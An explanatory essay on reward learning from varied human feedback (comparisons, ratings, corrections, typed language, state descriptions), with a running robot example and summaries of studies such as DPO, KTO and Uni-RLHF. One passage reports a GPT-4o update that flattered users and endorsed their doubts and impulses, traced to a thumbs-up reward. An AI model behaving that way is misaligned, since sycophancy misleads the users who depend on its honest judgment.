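The robot can also put its conclusions into words and let the user correct them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) do this for models that learn from people's choices. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, and condenses them into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. After each choice, the user sees what the model would conclude about them and can reject those statements or change how strong they are. The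 method then finds the preference weights θ that minimise

choice loss + (λ/2) ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The choice loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, θ̄ contains the weights implied by the user's edits, and λ and μ set how strongly the method pulls θ towards zero and towards θ̄, respectively.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Limiting the model to the discovered dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and the edits could improve those predictions further. In the room, the robot might tell the user "you probably don't mind the rug", and the user could correct it before it set off.

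The user can correct only the conclusions the system shows them. The discovered dimensions captured about 14–17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for chatbot responses. The remaining variation may not matter to anyone, but any preference based on it remains hidden.

### What the room already reveals

The robot can also learn without a description, for example from a vase that is still intact in a busy room. Suppose someone with the user's preferences has crossed the room five times without breaking the vase, choosing among the three paths by the formula with β = 1. The probability that the user cares about the vase then rises to 0.77. If the vase is still intact after 20 crossings, the probability is 0.95.

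The rug shows no trace of who walked on it, so the robot can learn about it only indirectly. Someone who avoided the rug but didn't care about the vase would have taken path C about half the time. The intact vase makes it unlikely that the user is such a person, so after five crossings the probability that the user minds the rug has dropped to 0.40, again a change in the wrong direction.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* turns this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It assumes that a noisily rational person has acted for T steps before the robot arrives, and that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights θ. The probability of finding the room in state s₀ is then

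P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past, s₀ | θ)

where the sum covers every sequence of states and actions that could have led there. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes s₀ most probable. For each possible past, it calculates how to change θ to make that past more likely. It then averages these changes, giving more weight to the pasts that better explain the room, and repeats the process. By working forward one step at a time, it avoids having to list every past separately. Finally, it adds the inferred reward to the reward for the robot's stated task.

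The researchers tested the algorithm in small grid worlds where the stated task left out something the person wanted. They compared it with a robot that followed only the stated task, one that also avoided changing anything, and one that avoided making any state unreachable.

| Grid world | Stated task only | Avoid changes | Keep states reachable | Learn from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
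| Moving toy train in the way | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery, not in the stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from the person's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoided changes broke the toy train to stop it from moving. Learning from the state of the room also worked when the person wanted the robot to change something. A robot that learned this way inferred from two apples in a basket that the person was collecting apples, and picked more.

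The algorithm failed to protect a distant vase that the person had no reason to go near. The vase would have survived whether or not the person cared about it, so the algorithm gave it almost no weight and the robot smashed it. This happened only when the algorithm was given the person's starting point. When it considered every possible starting point, some of the resulting routes passed the vase, and the robot learned to avoid it. The extra uncertainty helped only because those routes included chances to break the vase that this person never had.

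The algorithm also needs a rough estimate of how long people have been active. If the estimate is too short, almost any preference could explain the room. If it is too long, the algorithm still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much people want things done, because someone who had collected only two apples in 100 steps would not seem to care much about apples.

These experiments gave the robot a hand-picked list of features and full knowledge of how its world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with neural networks that learn the features and simulate human actions backwards in time. The method could reproduce a skill in simulated robots from a single state, taken while an expert was performing it. A lived-in room is harder to interpret because it may reflect several people's aims, as well as accidents and tasks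 nobody has done yet.

The preferences a robot infers from the state of a room can be correct and still conflict with what the user now asks for. Preferences inferred from people's past behaviour tend to favour leaving things as they are, while a new task usually involves changing something. The algorithm balances the two using a weight that the researchers tuned by hand. They suggest that the robot could instead tell the user about the conflict and ask what to do.

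## Why most methods accept only one form

Most methods that learn a reward from people accept only comparisons, although the same choice formula applies to comparisons, corrections and state descriptions. Researchers give several reasons, some more convincing than others.

### From robots to language models

Research on interactive agents used many forms of feedback before pairwise comparison became dominant with language models. In TAMER, a 2009 method, a person praised or criticised an agent's individual actions. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 study in which 20 people taught a robot through several input channels, in a simulated kitchen and a sorting task. The feedback helped the robot, but people could get frustrated when it ignored them. The survey by Metz and colleagues attributes RLHF's prominence to its success in fine-tuning language models, where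 pairwise comparison is the usual form of feedback.

Comparisons are easier to collect for text than for physical robots, because a language model can write two answers to the same prompt in seconds, while the room has to be reset before a robot can try again. Corrections are easier to give to a robot, since a person can push it with one hand but would have to rewrite a text to correct it.

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), collecting two forms of feedback but using only comparisons to train the reward model. People first wrote example answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained the reward model on the pairs within each ranking.

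### One likelihood and one loss

A method that accepts only comparisons needs just one formula for the probability of an answer and one loss. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two returns, so nobody has to decide how high a return must be to count as good.

Ratings take more work. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, rescale the predicted returns so that the worst trajectory in the data gets 0 and the best gets 1. The probability that a person gives rating i is then proportional to

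exp(−k (R̃ − bᵢ)(R̃ − bᵢ₊₁))

where R̃ is the rescaled return, bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper boundaries of that rating, and k reflects how consistent the person is. The method moves the boundaries during training so that the share of trajectories in each category matches the person's own ratings.

Suppose the user calls path B good and paths A and C bad. Under the correct reward function, the rescaled returns are 1 for B, 0.8 for A and 0 for C, so the boundary between bad and good falls at 0.9. With k at 30, the formula gives a 95% probability that the user calls A bad. But if the robot later finds a path much worse than C, the rescaled returns of A and C change, and so does the boundary. The Bradley-Terry formula uses neither rescaled returns nor a boundary.

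Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, depends on pairs more deeply. It starts from the penalty rule that explained the wrong-drawer failures. If x is the prompt, y a response and π₀ the original model, the best new model is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / η) / Z(x)

where a smaller η allows larger changes and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

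r(x, y) = η log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + η log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry formula then contains only probabilities that the language model can calculate:

P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η (log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)))))

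Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss and needs no reinforcement learning. Suppose a language model plans the robot's route and at first proposes path A 40% of the time and path B 20%. If the user prefers B and training swaps the two percentages, the formula's probability of the user's answer rises from 0.50 to 0.80 with η = 1.

A rating concerns only one response, so Z(x) doesn't cancel as it does with pairs, but methods can still learn from single responses. KTO, a method from 2024, uses responses individually marked as good or bad. It compares each one with an estimate of the model's average implied reward instead of with a second response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, who developed KTO, reported that it performed as well as or better than methods that need pairs.

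### Are comparisons easier and more consistent?

Kaufmann and colleagues consider comparisons generally easier to give than ratings, and less prone to bias and inconsistency. A rating depends on an unstated standard, such as how well the agent has been doing lately, whereas a comparison judges one behaviour against another.

The best evidence for this comes from outside reinforcement learning. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven online experiments with 100 people each. Some participants gave a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph, and others picked the item in each pair that they thought had the higher number. The researchers converted the first group's numbers into pairwise comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both groups.

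| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
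| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The times are medians for a whole task, not for one answer. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so their error is how often people disagreed with each other.

Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring in every task, even though a set of scores in theory contains at least as much information as the ranking it implies. People don't seem to compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting, so asking for scores adds errors that a direct comparison avoids.

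This doesn't settle which form gives the better final estimate, because a score can take 100 values and a comparison only two. Shah and colleagues prove that the squared error of both shrinks in proportion to the number of answers, so comparisons give the better estimate if their noise is low enough. But the upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so a designer can't use the theory to work out how low the noise must be. The researchers sensibly recommend trying both forms on a few items with known answers.

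Comparisons can lose their advantage over ratings when the rating scale is coarse. White and colleagues had 20 people train simulated robots for 30 minutes with ratings and 30 minutes with comparisons, using clips of one to two seconds and only two ratings, good and bad. Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, partly because a comparison requires watching two clips. Per clip, comparing was faster, at about 17 a minute. The agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better, and participants found rating less demanding.

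When one of the researchers rated a running robot on scales with two to eight levels, three to seven levels worked better than two or eight. Only one person gave ratings, with three runs per scale, so the result is weak evidence about the ideal number. White and colleagues also note that ratings can't distinguish between behaviours in the same category, and suggest starting with ratings and refining the result with comparisons.

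Writing a demonstration takes longer than comparing two outputs. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) estimated that people spent 2.5 minutes reading a passage, then 4 minutes writing a summary or 1.5 minutes comparing two. They usually made three comparisons per passage, so with reading time included, each comparison took 2.3 minutes and each written summary 6.5. A comparison yielded less than one bit of information and a summary potentially thousands, yet reinforcement learning from comparisons still did better than imitation, especially per hour of human time. Many of the bits in a summary probably describe wording that nobody cares about, so counting bits exaggerates the value of demonstrations.

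Comparisons take time, though. Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) call this a major bottleneck in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, and propose letting people label many states at once. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ten people with experience of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with each of two interfaces, one for judging pairs of clips and one for judging groups. Judging groups led to better policies in seven of the ten sessions, but a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in six.

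People also disagree when they make comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The evidence supports preferring comparisons to fine-grained scores, but not to every alternative, because none of these studies measured how comparisons differ from corrections or state descriptions in time or consistency.

### Tools and datasets

Researchers who want to study several forms of feedback need an interface for each, and until recently they had to build most of these themselves. White and colleagues complain that the code for one well-known method accepted only synthetic feedback, and that Christiano and colleagues' interface for human feedback was hard to set up. Two projects from 2023 and 2024 tried to solve this problem.

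RLHF-Blender is a configurable interface for ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and descriptive feedback. Users can rate an episode with a slider, drag episodes into order, or pick a moment and enter a better action. For descriptive feedback, they can brush over the important parts of an image. The software converts all feedback into a common format that records the behaviour it concerns, what the person said about it and when. The RLHF-Blender paper also discusses treating a desired goal state as descriptive feedback, which would come close to a state description.

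Metz and colleagues had not yet tested RLHF-Blender in a large user study when they published it. They hoped to learn how the reliability of feedback varies with the task, the person and the stage of training, and suggested combining these influences into one estimate of β. Researchers can use the interface to run such studies, but they still have to recruit participants.

Uni-RLHF did collect human feedback on a large scale. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, support five forms:

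- Comparisons of two clips.
- Attribute feedback, where people compare two clips on several qualities, such as speed and stride.
- Ratings of a single clip.
- Visual feedback, where people mark the objects that matter in an image.
- Keypoints, where people mark the important moments in a clip, such as picking up a key.

The list includes neither corrections nor state descriptions. About 100 paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning labelled data for 30 tasks. Although the platform was built for diverse feedback, the published datasets contain comparisons for 29 of these tasks and attribute feedback for one. The researchers chose comparisons for their large experiments because comparisons apply widely and cost little to collect.

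The smaller experiments with other forms of feedback were encouraging. After training on attribute feedback, a simulated walker could change its speed or posture on request. Five people watched three clips of walkers set to different levels of human likeness. All five correctly identified the most human-like walker, and four correctly identified the least. Keypoints raised an agent's average score from 60 to 132 in one maze and from 97 to 151 in another, although the results varied a lot between runs.

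Yuan and colleagues also tested how to get reliable labels from untrained workers. On a task where a car turns left at a junction, showing workers five examples with explanations increased their agreement with experts. Also filtering out unreliable labels raised agreement to 98%.

This figure is less impressive than it seems because the instructions nearly determined the answers. Workers had to prefer a car that reached the finish over one that didn't, then a car that avoided a collision, then the faster car. High agreement therefore shows that people can apply a list of rules, not that they share preferences. Someone who can write such a list has also already written much of the reward function.

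### No common scale

With one form of feedback, the size of the loss hardly matters, because doubling it has much the same effect as training with larger steps. With two, the designer minimises something like

total loss = w₁ × comparison loss + w₂ × rating loss

and has to choose the weights. Suppose the robot's predicted rating is off by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The squared error is 0.04. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same mistake costs 4. The comparison loss for a coin-flip guess is 0.69 either way, so relabelling the slider makes the rating error count for six times as much as that guess instead of about one-seventeenth.

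Metz and colleagues discuss three ways to combine forms of feedback. A designer can train a separate reward model for each form and combine their predictions by voting or averaging, train one model on a weighted sum of losses, or use the choice formula for every form. The choice formula turns each loss into the logarithm of a probability, so all the losses have the same unit, but the designer then has to set a β for each form. Later methods aim to learn the balance between forms from data.

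Balancing different feedback signals badly can affect a released product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

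However, developers who use only comparisons still face the problem of choosing weights. When they pool comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, they decide how many of each to include, and that proportion acts as a weight.

### Simulated people

Researchers often test their methods on programs that answer in place of people, because a program gives thousands of answers for free and the experimenter knows the true reward. Comparisons are easy to simulate because the program only has to add up the reward in each clip and pick the clip with the higher total.

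Simulating other forms of feedback requires more decisions. White and colleagues simulated ratings by dividing the range of possible rewards into equal parts. With a simulated four-legged robot, using more ratings made the results worse, and the researchers suspect that their choice of boundaries was the cause. A simulated correction requires a program that can find a better trajectory and decide how far the person would go towards it, and a simulated state description has to be put into words. A substantial part of the work in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) was building generators for six forms, and the researchers name real human feedback as a next step.

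Simulated answers can also mislead researchers about comparisons. Yuan and colleagues trained simulated walking, hopping and running robots on answers from a program and from people, using two kinds of reward model. The table shows average scores for one of their training algorithms, where 100 is expert performance.

| Reward model | Answers from a program | Answers from people |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 74.8 | 51.9 |
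| Transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |

A researcher who tested only on the program's answers would have picked the simple network, which did much worse with people. With another algorithm, the simple network did slightly better with both the program and people, so the ranking doesn't always reverse.

*On the Challenges and Practices of RL from Real Human Feedback* points out that developers need RLHF most where they have no true reward from which to generate synthetic feedback. Researchers study comparisons so much because they are easy to simulate, but that is not a reason to use them in practice. Testing on people takes time, however. Ghosal and colleagues needed about 45 minutes with each participant to collect two forms of feedback on a simple grid.

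### Turning other forms into pairs

A designer can convert several forms of feedback into comparisons instead of building a method that accepts them all. A push that moves the agent from path A to path B becomes "B is better than A", and something rated eight is ranked above something rated five. Meta did this with edits for its Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). People chose the better of two answers, marked how much better it was, and could then edit it to improve it. The developers ranked the edited answer above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one, and trained the model with DPO.

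Conversion takes little effort and lets developers keep their existing software, but it discards part of what the person expressed. The converted preferences may also differ from the ones people would have given directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both ratings and direct comparisons of the same language model outputs, and found that the two could contradict each other in as much as 60% of the data. Ties probably explain part of this. People gave equal ratings to 40.8% of the pairs, but called only 30.9% equal when they compared them directly. When people rated one output higher, they favoured the same output in the direct comparison more often than not.

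A dataset that mixes converted ratings with direct comparisons can contain pairs that were judged by different standards but have the same format. The reward model cannot distinguish them unless the developer records where each pair came from.

### The case for comparisons alone

The strongest argument for using only comparisons is that they require the fewest assumptions about the person. The agent supplies the options itself. With a correction such as a push, it has to guess which options the person had in mind, and with a sentence, it has to guess what the person meant. Each added form requires more such guesses. Comparisons also don't require the person to know how to do the task, or even to be able to describe what they want.

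Well-chosen comparisons can also make up for how little each one reveals. Suppose β is 1 and the user says twice that B is better than A, and five times that B is better than C. If slips are independent, the probability of the correct reward function rises from 0.25 to 0.95. At three to five seconds each, the seven answers take about half a minute. A designer might reasonably prefer this to spending weeks building a second interface, simulator and loss.

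This argument works best when answering takes people little effort and the agent can safely show them every behaviour that matters. The robot has to generate path C, and preferably simulate it so that no vase is broken. Neither condition is likely to hold when the environment is large and unfamiliar and there is only one busy user.

### What developers collect for language models

Language model developers publish only part of what they collect, but documents from 2025 show that they use several sources of reward besides comparisons. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct or a program passed its tests. For more open-ended requests, it used reward models trained on preferences. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data includes comparisons, written feedback and edits. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes rewards from several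 sources, including ratings from ChatGPT users.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 partly on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, some of them written by people. A rubric resembles a state description because it describes the desired result but not how to produce it. But Kimi K2 applied its rubrics by comparing answers in pairs, so this richer form of feedback still reached the model as comparisons.

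## What is lost when the form is restricted

Restricting an agent to one form of feedback can have three disadvantages. The agent may be unable to learn which of two reward functions is right, however much feedback it gets, because people would give the same feedback under both. Learning can also take more of the user's time than it would with another form. And the user may know about a problem that the agent never asks about. More feedback of the same form makes up for slow learning, but it does not remove the other two disadvantages.

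### Rewards that no amount of feedback can separate

By Bayes' rule, the agent's relative confidence in two reward functions changes only if they assign the feedback different probabilities. If they assign the same probability to every possible piece of feedback, the agent never learns which is right. This matters only if such pairs exist and confusing them changes what the agent does.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that many pairs of reward functions fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. The reward function is then only partially identifiable. For each kind of feedback, they work out which changes to the reward would leave the data the same, assuming that people behave exactly as the learning algorithm expects.

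One such change is potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 1 and the potential of each position in the room is minus its distance from the goal. The robot then gains an extra point for every step towards the goal and loses one for every step away. It starts 6 steps from the goal, so every complete path gains 6 points, and no comparison of complete paths can reveal the change. Comparisons of short clips can reveal it if people add up the rewards in each clip, but not if they judge clips by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, because potential shaping doesn't affect regret. It doesn't affect which policy is best either, so an agent that misses the change loses nothing by acting on the wrong reward.

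Demonstrations can hide a more harmful change. Suppose one route passes so close to a vase that the vase breaks half the time. One user loses 10 points whenever it breaks. Another doesn't care about the vase but finds close passes unnerving, and loses 5 points each time. Both lose an average of 5 points per pass, so they would take the route equally often. Asking each user to compare a pass that broke the vase with one that didn't would tell them apart. The difference matters if someone glues the vase down so that it breaks on only one pass in a hundred. The first user then loses an average of 0.1 points per pass, while the second still loses 5.

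Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of confusion has no limit. If the feedback can't reveal such a change, the learned reward could give an action any average value in a new environment where its outcomes have different probabilities. The proof requires a reward that depends on an action's outcome. It also shows what an algorithm could conclude from the data, not what it usually would.

The table lists the changes that unlimited feedback of each kind still can't reveal.

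| Feedback | Changes to the reward that it can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping, if all starting states have the same potential; rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number; rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, other changes that keep single steps in the same order and zero rewards at zero |
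| Demonstrations by a noisily rational person | Potential shaping; moving reward between the outcomes of an action without changing the average; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states they visit, and almost any change elsewhere |

People who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about their preferences than people who never do. With β at 1, a user who picks B over A 88% of the time values B about 2 points higher, and one who picks it 98% of the time values it about 4 points higher. A user who never makes mistakes would pick B every time in both cases, which shows only that B is better.

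The size of the difference between paths matters when the agent has to weigh risks. Suppose an error-free user ranks the paths B, A, C. If g is 2, this ranking is consistent with a vase penalty v of either 4 or 10 points. A new 6-step route stays off the rug but has a one in four chance of breaking the vase. Its average return is −7 if v is 4 and −8.5 if v is 10, so it is better than path B in the first case and worse in the second. The user could show which penalty is right by comparing path C with a 14-step detour that breaks nothing, but the robot has to generate that question.

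Mistakes are a risky way to measure how strongly people feel. The result holds only if the same pair comes up many times, the slips follow the formula exactly, and β is known. People may also repeat an answer because they remember it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how people's behaviour relates to their preferences. They work out exactly how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model before the agent draws faulty conclusions.

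Partial identifiability is a weak argument against comparisons in particular. If the agent can ask about every pair of clips, comparisons leave very little of the reward function undetermined, and less than demonstrations do.

### Turning a push into a pair

Real agents ask about far fewer pairs. If the robot asks only about A and B, the probability that the user minds the vase stays at 0.50 no matter how many answers the user gives.

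Converting other feedback into pairs can have the same effect. The push from path A onto path B raises that probability to 0.64 if the robot reads it as a choice among all three paths, but leaves it at 0.50 if the robot converts it into "B is better than A". The probability of the correct reward function is 0.56 with the first reading and 0.44 with the converted pair.

However, a comparison can also convey the missing information. If the robot asks about B and C and the user answers "B", the probability that they mind the vase rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The loss therefore comes from which question the converted pair answers, not from using comparisons. The designer could also convert the push into two pairs, B over A and B over C. This gives a probability of 0.67 for the vase, slightly more than the correct 0.64, because it counts one decision as two.

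The single pair can still be the safer choice when the designer doesn't know whether the user could have pushed the robot onto path C. It loses some information, but it avoids inferring a preference about C that the user may have had no way to express.

### How much each piece of feedback narrows the reward

Slow learning is a real loss only if another form of feedback would give the agent more information in the same amount of the user's time, and if that time is scarce. In the room, a free choice among the three paths gives the robot 0.62 bits on average, compared with 0.55 for the most informative comparison. The advantage is small here because there are only three paths. A comparison can give at most one bit, while a choice among 100 options can give up to 6.6.

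The machine-teaching study by Larian and colleagues measures this kind of difference for comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and stop signals. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the right answer selects what to show the learner. Here the teacher is a program that knows the true reward and never makes a mistake. The reward is a weighted sum of features, so each piece of feedback becomes one or more constraints on the weights w:

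w · (Φ(better trajectory) − Φ(worse trajectory)) ≥ 0

where Φ adds up the features along a trajectory, with later steps counting for less. The smaller the share of possible weights that satisfies every constraint, the more the feedback has taught the learner.

With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed down the reward most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stop signals. Larian and colleagues also prove that comparisons do better than each of the other three, as long as some comparison adds a constraint that the other form doesn't imply.

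This follows almost directly from how the feedback is modeled. A correction, such as a push, is treated as a comparison between the robot's trajectory and a better one with the same start. A demonstration ranks the best trajectory above others with the same start, but doesn't rank those others against each other. Each form is therefore a restricted set of comparisons, and unlimited comparisons include them all. The proof for corrections relies on comparisons between trajectories that start in different places, which people may find hard to judge. It also leaves out anything a push reveals about other trajectories, such as the user's decision not to push the robot onto a third path.

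The result for demonstrations reversed when feedback was limited. On a small grid with two kinds of cell, the researchers drew 1 to 20 random pieces of feedback and repeated each draw 100 times. Demonstrations left the fewest candidate reward functions at every budget. A single demonstration ruled out most of them, because it shows the best action in every state along the way. Comparisons came close to demonstrations only after 15 to 20 answers. Corrections and stop signals improved slowly and then levelled off, because new ones mostly repeated constraints the learner already had.

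These results are per piece of feedback, and a demonstration counts as one piece however long it takes. People summarising books needed nearly three times as long to write a summary as to make a comparison. The teacher in this study also never makes mistakes, whereas the participants in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment made many more mistakes when demonstrating than when comparing. The study therefore shows that demonstrations can contain more information than comparisons, but not that demonstrating is the better use of a real user's limited time.

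### Saying what should change

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, measured people's time. In their method, the user watches one trajectory and types how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove". Like a correction, this feedback starts from the robot's attempt, but the user doesn't have to carry out the change.

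The robot learns to represent trajectories and sentences as vectors. Its training data consist of pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence that describes the difference between them. If φ is the vector of the trajectory the user watched and ψ is the vector of their sentence, φ + ψ represents an imagined trajectory with the requested change. The robot then learns from two kinds of pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss:

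- The imagined trajectory is better than the original.
- The imagined trajectory is better than φ + ψ′, where ψ′ represents a sentence the user could have typed but didn't.

If the user watches path A and types "stay off the rug", the robot learns from the first kind of pair that path B, which avoids the rug, is better than A. It learns from the second kind that avoiding the rug matters more to the user than, say, going faster. In simulations, the robot learned better from both kinds together than from either alone, which suggests that converting a sentence into a single pair discards useful information. The second kind still carries the usual risk of reading too much into what the user left out.

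In the user study, ten people taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan on a stove. Each gave 20 comparisons and 20 typed sentences about randomly chosen trajectories. Half started with the comparisons and half with the sentences.

| Measure | Comparisons | Typed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the survey afterwards | Baseline | 23.9% higher |
| Time per answer, including typing | Baseline | 11.3% shorter |
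| People who found it time-efficient | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| People who found it adaptable | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| People who found it convenient | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Typing a sentence took less time overall than comparing trajectories because people had to watch only one trajectory instead of two. After every five answers, people also rated the behaviour the robot had learned, and these ratings were higher with sentences than with comparisons (p < 0.05).

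The results are encouraging, but the 23.9% figure comes from survey questions about things like trust and how quickly the robot seemed to adapt, so it doesn't measure how accurately the robot learned the reward. The study was also very small. Ratings for the sentence method dropped from the fifth answer to the tenth, and Yang and colleagues think this may be due to chance or to people becoming stricter.

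The later journal version, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), repeats the two percentages and adds another limitation. The same ten people had given typed feedback in an earlier experiment, where the robot improved one trajectory step by step, and this may have influenced their answers.

Typed feedback also needs more preparation. Hirota and colleagues first collected 321 trajectories and 496 sentences about the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. They acknowledge that the robot can learn only from feedback about objects it saw in this preparation. In about one in six simulated test cases, the robot also misjudged the direction of the change a sentence described.

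The comparisons were also at a disadvantage because the robot chose the pairs at random. Hirota and colleagues ran another study with ten people to test whether choosing informative trajectories improves typed feedback. Survey scores rose by 8.31%, but ratings of the learned behaviour did not improve significantly. Neither paper compares typed feedback with well-chosen comparisons, so some of the advantage of typed feedback may come from the poor choice of pairs.

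### What the agent never asks about

What a robot learns from comparisons depends on which pairs the user is asked to compare. In the usual training loop, those pairs come from the robot's own recent behaviour. Once it has learned to prefer path B to path A, it has little reason to try path C, so the comparison that would teach it to be careful around a vase may never come up. A user who could speak freely would tell it this directly.

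A robot that chooses its questions well would avoid this problem in the room. It would ask the user to compare A with C, the comparison with the highest expected information, and an answer of "A" would immediately raise the probability that the user minds the vase to 0.67. But the robot can ask this only if it knows that path C exists and if its reward function includes the vase.

Even then, the robot may take a while to reach the right question. Suppose the room contains 20 objects and the user cares about only one of them. If the robot asks about one object at a time and the user always answers correctly, it needs about ten questions on average. If each comparison sets half of the remaining objects against the other half, it needs four or five. If allowed to describe what matters, the user could name the object in one sentence.

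Larian and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of question matters. In grids with patches of lava, where touching lava was by far the worst thing the agent could do, the learner learned less from randomly chosen comparisons than from randomly chosen stop signals. Most pairs of trajectories barely differed in how much lava they touched, while the stops tended to come just before the agent entered the lava. When the teacher selected the feedback carefully, comparisons were no longer at a disadvantage. In one set of lava grids, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations each reduced the average regret to zero, while stop signals left it at 0.188.

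But this teacher knew the true reward, which an agent choosing its own questions does not. The experiment therefore supports comparisons chosen by someone who already knows what matters. Letting users pick two of the robot's past trajectories and say which was better might help. They could then draw attention to the vase without a new form of feedback, provided that the robot has already done something they object to. The robot would still miss what it could learn from a user's decision to push it instead of comparing trajectories.

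Other forms of feedback don't automatically solve the problem either, because neither a push nor a sentence can teach the robot about a vase that its reward function leaves out. Free expression helps most when the agent can represent a concern but has too many possible concerns to ask about each one. When the agent can't represent the concern, an open text box still lets someone read the complaint and add the missing feature, which isn't possible with only a pair of buttons.

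### When one form is enough

Partial identifiability does no harm if all the reward functions consistent with the feedback lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the kinds of feedback they study are enough to find the best policy, as long as the agent stays in the environment where it learned. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they can fail to show how strongly people feel about a risk.

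The damage can also be small without being zero. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring it as

min over x of max over r of L(r, x)

where x is what the agent chooses to do, r is any reward function that still fits the feedback, and L is how much the agent loses if r is the true one. The agent picks the option whose worst case is least bad. If that worst case is still unacceptable, it needs more feedback.

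Suppose the user has said that B is better than A and the robot treats the answer as error-free. It then knows that g is 2, but v could be 0 or 10. Path B is best in both cases, so not knowing about the vase costs nothing. If a sofa blocks path B, the losses are:

| Choice | Loss if the user doesn't mind the vase | Loss if the user minds the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Path A | 2 | 0 |
| Path C | 0 | 8 |

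If the robot has to commit to one path, it should take A, and it can lose at most 2 points. One answer that A is better than C would remove this uncertainty by ruling out v = 0.

Lazzati and Metelli point out that most methods instead pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the data and act as if it were correct. A robot that happened to pick v = 0 would take path C and break the vase. A robot that keeps its full posterior would take path A, which has an expected return of −10, compared with −13 for C. How much is lost by restricting the form therefore depends partly on whether the agent keeps track of its uncertainty. However, the worst case is hard to compute for large problems, and Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm only estimates how much better one policy is than another.

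Little is also lost when the user couldn't have used the other forms anyway. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot learned a backflip from people who could recognise a good one but would have struggled to steer the robot's joints through one.

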